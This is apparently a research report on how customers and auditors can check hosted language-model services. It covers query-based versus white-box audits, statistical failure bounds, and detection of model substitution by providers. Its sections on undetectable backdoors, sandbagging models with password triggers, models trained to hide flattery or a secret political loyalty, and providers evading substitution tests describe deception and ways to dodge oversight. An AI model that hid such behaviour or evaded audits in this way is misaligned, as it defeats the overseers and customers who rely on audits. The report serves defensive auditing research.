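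Suppose the insurer's auditor spends three days trying to make the claims assistant reveal another claimant's details. If the provider switches to a weaker model on the second day, the final success rate mixes results from two models and may not be accurate for either. The auditor might also blame the insurer's new instructions for a change the provider caused. With a strict limit on requests, there might not be time to repeat the test.

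Brundage and colleagues say they relied on their own experience where they found no published sources, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate models. So their list is credible evidence that these problems occur, but it does not show how often or at which providers. The list dates from January 2026, and some providers may have improved since.

A provider could fix most of these problems without revealing secrets such as its weights or training data. It could keep one version available for the length of an audit, announce changes in advance and raise the limit on requests. At present, such terms depend mostly on the developer's goodwill and on private contracts, which vary from case to case. Companies also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's test questions, even though training on them could inflate a later model's score.

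### Government chat assistants

Public auditors have recently begun to examine chat assistants, but none appears to have published a security audit that extends to the company running the assistant's language model. The closest example is a national review by the internal watchdog of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026). The watchdog began the review in October 2025 and finished analysing the evidence in February 2026. The review covered clinical use of two general-purpose assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and focused mainly on patient safety.

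The reported problems were in VA's own management, and VA could have corrected them all without learning anything new about the models. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gave an early warning that the department's health service had no formal process for reporting, tracking and responding to safety problems with generative AI. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA also did not centrally evaluate the prompts staff used or the answers they received, and had not classed the assistants as "high-impact", although clinicians used them for patient documentation.

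The insurer could make the same mistake. If claims handlers noticed that the assistant sometimes mixed up two claimants' documents but had nowhere to report it, nobody would see the pattern, even though the insurer could get the evidence from its own logs and staff.

In Australia, Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered QChat, a generative AI assistant for state employees, and a camera system that detects drivers who use phones or do not wear seatbelts. Like the AstraZeneca audit, it was about ethical risks. It recommended giving agencies that use tools such as QChat access to content safety information, which the office said would help them manage the risks. An agency without this information is in a similar position to the insurer, which cannot see what the claims-software company's filters have blocked.

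The camera system shows that good contract management is not enough either. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the transport department had controls to manage its contracts and protect privacy, but it had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy required. As a result, it did not know whether it had identified all the risks. The camera programme was older than the policy, which may explain the omission.

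## What can testing from outside establish?

An auditor who cannot inspect a provider's model can still test it. The insurer's auditor, for example, might send the claims assistant thousands of test claims and check every answer. Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on how useful such tests are, and those positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

### The case against relying on queries

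Casper and colleagues argue that a language model accepts so many different texts that auditors can try only a tiny fraction and have to guess which ones matter. Auditors therefore tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs cause, such as backdoors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about tests for dangerous abilities. A developer who knows the auditors' questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

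Deeper access makes the search for failures more efficient. Researchers first developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, on an open model whose weights they could read. An auditor with the weights can also change a model's internal state directly, without first finding a text that would cause the same change, which makes some failures easier to find.

Querying a model can prove that a failure exists, but it gives poor evidence that one does not. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the flattery did not happen. An auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on,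 which is much stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way.

Access to training data and internal records lets an auditor look for poisoned examples and see which tests the developer has already run, so that the auditor can run different ones. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade the public or a regulator to trust an untrustworthy system. They consider deeper access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit.

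### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine what each kind of evidence can prove about the system people will use. Training data cannot prove how that system behaves, because the same data can produce very different models depending on the developer's other choices. The training procedure and the model's design have the same limitation. Establishing how the finished model behaves requires examining the model itself, and the least intrusive way to do that is to send it queries. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

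Providers are more likely to agree to an audit that uses queries, because queries reveal little about their code or data. The auditor can also test situations that have not happened yet, such as a flood that brings in thousands of claims at once. The same tests work on different models, so the auditor does not have to redesign the audit when the provider changes its architecture.

Cen and Alur argue that a model is easier to audit than a group of people. Staff who know that someone is checking their hiring decisions can misreport their preferences, whereas query results from a model are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. For a hosted service, this holds only if the provider serves the same model to the auditor and to claimants, and the model behaves the same way during a test as it does in ordinary use.

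### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide how much evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a statistical test. They write f for the system and g for a requirement, and define the system as compliant when g(f) ≤ 0. The insurer might require that the assistant put another claimant's details into no more than 0.1% of its drafts. If p is the true rate of such failures, then

g(f) = p − 0.001

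The auditor must then choose a starting presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The auditor can presume that the assistant complies and look for evidence that it doesn't, or presume that it doesn't comply until the evidence shows otherwise. This choice determines who carries the burden of proof. A provider presumed compliant gains by handing over as little as possible, because thin evidence is not enough to overturn the presumption, while presuming non-compliance gives the provider a reason to cooperate.

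The rules under New York City's law on automated hiring tools require independent bias audits to use enough data to be "statistically significant", but leave open this choice of starting presumption. A statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it, so an auditor who presumes that a hiring tool is fair cannot produce a statistically significant finding of fairness, however much data the employer supplies.

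The auditor also has to set a tolerance, which is the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting the presumption. The auditor must then state assumptions about where the evidence came from, which Cen and Alur call the model of the test. Without these assumptions, the auditor cannot calculate any error rate.

### The insurer's numbers

Suppose the auditor presumes that the assistant fails more than 0.1% of the time, then sends it 3,000 test claims and finds no failures. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

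(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

An assistant with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so the auditor can reject the presumption of a higher rate at a tolerance of 5%. But if the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.1% still allows 200 failures. The true number may be zero, and lowering this upper limit takes many more tests.

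| Test claims, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 200,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

The last row needs more test claims than the insurer receives real ones in a year.

Even these figures depend on conditions that are easy to break. If the auditor makes 3,000 test claims by rewording 30 old ones, the claims are not independent and provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent claims would. If the old claims all date from the summer, they do not represent claims for burst pipes in January. The provider must also keep the model unchanged throughout the test, and the auditor must be able to recognise a failure. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data from one audit to the next invalidates the statistics. An insurer that adjusts its system prompt until the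 assistant passes all 3,000 tests would need a new set to learn how good the assistant is.

The bound also says nothing about an attacker, because an attacker does not choose claims at random. Imagine a backdoor that makes the assistant recommend approval when the invoice number contains a secret eight-character code, with each character drawn at random from 32 symbols. The code holds 40 bits of information, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. Even if every test invoice carried a different random code, the chance of hitting the right one would be

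3,000 / 2^40 ≈ 0.0000000027

or about 3 in a billion. The person who planted the backdoor knows the code and needs only one claim. The auditor's bound would still be correct, since the failure rate on ordinary claims would be practically zero.

Cen and Alur's method can express requirements about the worst case as well as the average. For a worst-case requirement, the auditor would specify the most harm that any input in a given set may cause. One answer over that limit would prove a violation, but a random sample of answers within it could not rule one out. Casper and colleagues agree that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and Cen and Alur require the auditor to state those assumptions before starting. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is not always enough, because it cannot reveal a developer's intentions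 or whether the developer followed good practice.

Cen and Alur still disagree with Casper and colleagues about how often an auditor needs more than outside testing. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because audits tailored to each system cannot be run on a large scale. Their main example, the New York law, concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups, which sampling measures well. A security audit has to consider people who deliberately search for the worst case, so Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger there.

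### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the 40-bit example, the auditor fails because there are too many codes to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models there is no practical way to find a backdoor, even by methods other than guessing, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they appear.

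In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that approves or refuses loans. Like the trainer in *BadNets*, a malicious company could pass the bank's accuracy check. It could then secretly sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

The first theorem covers a bank that can only send applications and read decisions. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key.

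The malicious company adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of every application as a possible signature. The classifier decides as usual unless the signature is valid, in which case the checker gives whatever answer the company wants. Almost no ordinary application will contain a valid signature. The bank would have to forge one to find even a single application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works however the classifier was trained. Seeing some applications with valid signatures would not help the bank, or a rival criminal, make new ones.

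Someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Their second theorem covers an inspector with white-box access, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on these problems. As long as the problems remain hard, no efficient program can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. This version is less convenient for the attacker, because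 anyone who sees one altered application can learn to alter others.

Both theorems concern classifiers that choose between two answers, so neither shows that the insurer's language model could contain a backdoor that a white-box inspector would miss. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive normal training, which adjusts all of a network's layers after the random start. They describe the result for that backdoor as a proof of concept. They also suspect that an attacker who poisons the training data would leave traces that existing methods could find.

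The first construction is more worrying for a customer of a hosted service, although the theorem does not cover this case. A malicious provider could run the signature checker as ordinary software beside the model instead of building it into the neural network, and the insurer would still see only the answers.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the white-box result and identify a weakness in it. They point out that with the lattice-based backdoor, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively, so the key gives its owner no special power. Their own construction does give the owner that power, and it works on networks with many layers. The first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input. In the later layers, small input changes must produce small output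 changes, and vice versa, and the inputs must be whole numbers.

Under those conditions, the trainer can change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient attackers without the trainer's secret cannot do the same. Honestly trained and altered networks are also so close statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a slight chance of telling them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on small pictures of clothing.

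Extensions to language models are less convincing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) hides the backdoor with obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far too inefficient to use, and note that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled programs. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another construction prevents an inspector from triggering the backdoor but does not make it fully undetectable.

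### What auditors find with different access

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have addressed the dispute by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them. Queries worked well when the fault affected many inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, and others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had an implausible jump at some age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

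The AI also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed a test chosen in advance, mostly because they were real but too small to count. These models take only 25 inputs, and each underestimated group contained 6% to 13% of the patients, whereas a secret invoice code would affect almost nobody.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this figure to 58% by using a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the tested model to continue.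 Tools that read or altered the tested model's internals were less successful, and one reduced the figure to 22.3%.

The result suggests that deeper access doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that a customer's access is enough. Getting a model to continue raw text requires more than an ordinary chat interface, and the insurer's auditor could not do it through an intermediary that adds instructions to every request. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

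Querying was much less effective at exposing a narrower behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it. None of the five questioning methods exposed it, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method exposed it 17% of the time.

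Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each training set. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. These samples are small, but a single flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation. The study did not test white-box methods.

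More access did not guarantee success in a contest run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability in tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two, using transcripts, prompts and probes (simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity). It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models, which the first team had given odd habits as a distraction.

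In a second round, the auditors could also train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. The contest cannot give reliable detection rates because it had only one team of auditors and so few models.

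Reading the weights has had mixed results. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights. The language model caught 40 of 47 versions with a backdoor and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When it instead read a comparison of the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it caught 46 of the 47. Another common type of fine-tuning adds small matrices to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Of 48 backdoored versions made this way, the language model caught none from the weights and 41 from the outputs.

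That comparison used outputs, but it required the probabilities of possible next words and an earlier version of the model that the auditor already trusted. An insurer whose black-box testing is limited to finished answers has neither.

The auditor's tools also matter. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two fine-tuned versions without software tools and tried to pick the one with a backdoor. It was right 13 times out of 32 in one test and 17 out of 32 in another, no better than chance. Microsoft's purpose-built scanner did far better, detecting 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which cautions that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

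An attacker who knows how a backdoor detection method works can prepare for it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, but from none of 16 built to evade the method. Auditors can also misread evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that internal evidence alone did not improve an AI auditor's reports and led it to misuse evidence more often.

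The insurer has its own logs, which a complete outsider lacks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes access to such records as a form of grey-box access. If someone used the secret invoice code, the logs would contain the input that 3,000 random tests had missed. An investigator could replay that claim with a different invoice number and see whether the recommendation changed. This would work only after an attack, and only if someone had noticed that the original recommendation was wrong.

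## Can a customer tell when the provider changes the model?

Suppose the claims assistant passes all 3,000 of the auditor's test claims. The result supports a failure rate below 0.1%, but only for the model that answered those claims. If the provider later replaces that model, the result doesn't cover the new one, even if the name stays the same. The insurer therefore needs to know when the model changes so that it can test again.

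### Kinds of change

Providers announce some changes, such as new versions, and some also announce that they will reroute certain requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 either go to a less capable model or get blocked. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned developers that requests resembling cybersecurity work might go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model they had chosen. An auditor who attacks the claims assistant may send such requests, and could therefore test the fallback model while claimants use the main one.

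Other changes can happen without notice. A provider may update the weights or the system prompt without changing the model's name. It may quantize the model, which slightly alters its answers. It may send every request to a cheaper model, or it may send only a fraction of them, which researchers call partial substitution. Faults in the serving software can also make answers worse, even when nobody meant to change the model.

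### Two cases from a provider's own account

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of these requests. A user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

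Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause. The effect depended on where customers bought the service. On Amazon's platform, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Evaluators have reported that some providers lower quality because of demand or server load, but Anthropic says it never does this.

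The second case involved the settings around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant and two related products worse in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

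Anthropic says its API was not affected, so customers who called the models directly with their own software did not have these problems. The insurer could still have similar ones, because its intermediary can also change settings and instructions.

### Comparing two sets of answers

If the auditor has a trusted copy of the advertised model, it can send the same prompts to the copy and to the service and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The presumption is that both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings. The test measures the difference between the sets with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

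MMD = average k(P, P) + average k(Q, Q) − 2 × average k(P, Q)

P stands for the copy's answers and Q for the service's. The function k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If one model wrote everything, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the MMD should be close to zero. To test whether a higher value could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the real one, the auditor rejects the presumption that one model wrote both sets.

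The test needs only text from the provider. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, or access points, through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, they found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

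A difference does not prove that the provider has changed the model. In a later experiment, the same test flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Because the auditor sends each prompt several times, a dishonest provider can also easily evade the test by watching for repeated prompts and answering them with the genuine model.

### How providers can evade simple checks

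Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main methods against providers who try to avoid detection. One way to do so is to mix two models. If ρ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the customer sees

P(mixed) = (1 − ρ) × P(genuine) + ρ × P(substitute)

where each P gives the probability of every possible answer. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%. That was also its false-alarm rate, so the test was no better than chance.

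Other text-based methods were also weak. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make it claim to be something else. Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time at telling a quantized model from the original. Quantization also hardly changed scores on standard tests. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

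The strongest software method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. For each token y in an answer, the auditor calculates

d = | log P(y) from the service − log P(y) from the trusted copy |

This difference should be close to zero if the models are the same, but differences in hardware and software also produce small discrepancies, and Cai and colleagues do not give a threshold or an error rate. The method also fails if the provider withholds the probabilities. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock service provided them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to hide a change, and they saw more promise in hardware that can prove which model ran.

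### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for a provider to recognise. The auditor takes ordinary questions from real conversations, sends each one to the service only once, and generates 100 answers to it on a local copy of the model. The copy then scores all 101 answers. At each step it lists the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the positions of the tokens actually used. The rank of the service's answer is

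r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After n questions, the auditor sorts the ranks from lowest to highest and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

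Here r(i) is the i-th lowest rank, and the sum covers all n ranks. The auditor reports a difference if the genuine model would produce an ω² at least this large less than 5% of the time. In practice, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials when the only difference was the type of graphics processor.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. Average power was 39% to 64% for models with weights compressed to four bits, but only 5% to 13% for eight-bit versions. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore safety rules, at 86% to 90%, which is encouraging for security audits.

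The method requires the model's full weights, and Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could send the genuine model any question likely to produce an unusual rank.

### Allowing for legitimate settings

Honest providers can run the same model in different ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and may discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. These choices change the answers, so a test that treats one configuration as correct can wrongly flag an honest provider for changing the model.

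In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these settings from substitution. They observe that a different setting tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The auditor therefore corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that are still unusual.

First, a local copy of the advertised model scores each answer. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score higher. For each position in the answer, the copy also calculates the surprisal it would expect on average, H, and the variance, σ². At temperature T, the answer's score is

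z(T) = Σ [s(T) − H(T)] / √Σ σ²(T)

with both sums taken over all the tokens in the answer. A score of 3 means that the text is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own writing would typically be. The auditor then tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all the answers add up closest to zero. The test statistic is the number of answers still above 3 at that temperature:

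K = number of answers with z > 3

To set the limit for K, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that K exceeds in no more than 5% of simulated audits, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on 26 endpoints they considered honest, which served either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest rate was 6.9%, above the 5% target but within the 10% they had decided to accept. They judged honesty from the companies' own descriptions and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so the 26 could have included a provider that was secretly substituting models.

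They then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect this.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
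| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. After Mei and colleagues adapted the two earlier tests to allow the same legitimate settings, those tests had no power against the main substitutes on short answers. The new test performed worst against the previous release of the same model. When that release came from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it in longer answers, even with 400 requests or a substitution rate of 25%. A provider that was slow to upgrade some of its servers might therefore go unnoticed.

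API-TAIL is also not designed to catch quantization, because it treats models with compressed weights as legitimate. But in 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged one endpoint that openly added its own system prompt. The insurer's intermediary adds instructions to every request, so the test could raise an alarm even if the provider was honest.

A dishonest provider could keep substitution rare or use a closely related model. A provider that knew the method could also score each substitute answer with the genuine model and withhold the unusual ones, though this would reduce its savings. Mei and colleagues did not test the method against such a provider.

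### A rule for daily tests

One API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 US cents in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor, so a customer could afford to run it every day. But a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

false alarms a year, even if the provider never changed anything. If the insurer repeated its full security audit each time, it would soon run out of money or start ignoring the alarms.

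The customer could make each daily test stricter, but it would then miss more real changes. Dividing 5% by 365 gives a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.014%, which limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. The customer could instead wait for alarms on consecutive days. The following figures assume that the daily results are independent and that the test has a 69% chance of detecting a real change each day.

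| Rule for starting a new audit | False alarms per year | Average time to detect a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 18 | 1.4 days |
| Alarms on two consecutive days | 0.9 | 3.5 days |
| Alarms on three consecutive days | 0.05 | 6.6 days |

Waiting for two alarms removes most of the false ones and delays detection by about two days. But the rule fails if the results are not independent. For example, the insurer may get false alarms day after day if it compares every day's answers with the same stored sample and that sample happens to be unusual. It should therefore collect a new reference sample before treating repeated alarms as confirmation.

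A customer who waits longer between tests can also miss a temporary fault. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about a software update that made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. A customer testing daily would have run only two or three tests in that period.

### When there is no trusted copy

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the advertised model's weights, so they work only for open-weight models. If the insurer's assistant runs on a closed model, nobody outside the provider has the weights needed to run either test.

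The insurer could still check the intermediary against the provider's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks two services to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models pick each option at different rates, so a difference in rates between the services suggests that the intermediary is using another model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. However, a change of settings can also trigger an alarm, and the method relies on the provider's own API being trustworthy.

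To check the provider itself, the customer can only compare the service with its own past. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally chooses the same first token every time. With a tied prompt it switches between the two, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The auditor finds up to five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later asks for three more. For each prompt, the difference between the old and new answers is

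TV = ½ Σ | share of answers then − share of answers now |

with the sum taken over every token that appeared. TV runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no tokens in common.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To avoid reacting to noise, they counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. They found eight lasting changes. In one, which Together AI had announced in its public changelog, requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 began going to a newer model with twice as many parameters. Most of the others remain unexplained. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 US cents per endpoint per year. The method does not work on every endpoint, and in a separate search of 131, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%.

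This kind of test shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the assistant has become less secure. For the insurer, the cause could also be a change in the intermediary's instructions. A comparison with past behavior also can't show that the model was originally the advertised one. A backdoor already in the model on the first day of monitoring would be part of the baseline.

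It can be unclear what counts as an unchanged model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that most identity tests check whether one model has replaced another, but an endpoint's behaviour may vary while the provider still considers the model the same.

### What version pinning and change notices guarantee

Version pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model by its exact name. The alternative is to use an alias, a general name that the provider can later point to a different version. OpenAI warns that "alias resolution can change" for its restricted cybersecurity models. If the insurer pins the version and the provider honours the pin, a new release will not replace the audited model without the insurer's agreement. The pin works only while the provider keeps that version running, and Together AI's redirect shows that even a name with a version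 number can lead to another model.

Pinning a version also does not prevent every change in the service. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected requests for specific versions, so pinning Sonnet 4 would not have prevented them. A pin may not stop a provider from sending risky requests to a fallback model or changing its own filters. The insurer may not control the pin, since the intermediary chooses the model. In that case, the insurer would need a contract requiring the intermediary to keep the same version and pass on the provider's notices.

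An insurer that receives a change notice knows when to repeat its tests, ideally before the new version goes live. The notice would be useful for a security audit only if it covered changes to system prompts, filters, numerical precision and routing as well as new weights. A version number with every answer would help too, but the provider generates that number, and an undetected routing error could make it wrong.

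A provider cannot notify customers of faults it has not yet found. *Model output quality* (2025), posted on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes of that summer's problems. The first fault had begun 38 days earlier.

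## What do a provider's audit reports leave for the customer to check?

A provider with thousands of customers could not let each of them send an auditor to inspect its training records and servers. Unless a law or contract gives a customer that right, the provider usually pays an independent auditor to examine its controls and shares the report with customers. Controls are the safeguards the provider runs routinely, such as having a second engineer approve every change to a model's settings. The insurer can learn something from the report about stages its own auditor cannot inspect, provided it knows what the provider's auditor examined.

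### One audit for many customers

Many of these audits follow ISAE 3000. *ISAE 3000*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, describes it as the overarching standard for assurance outside financial reporting. The standard sets rules for how an auditor gathers evidence and reports on it, but it does not define a secure cloud service, so the auditor also needs a set of criteria. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* notes that an AI audit may examine a model's behaviour or a process, for example by checking whether a company has carried out a risk assessment. Two reports under ISAE 3000 can therefore give a customer very different information.

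The most familiar American report is SOC 2, which uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a comparable catalogue for cloud services, called C5. *C5:2025 Community Draft and Major Changes* (Dethlefs and Nelms, 2025) stresses that a C5 report is an auditor's opinion and that no official body certifies the provider. Both authors work for Coalfire, which sells these audits.

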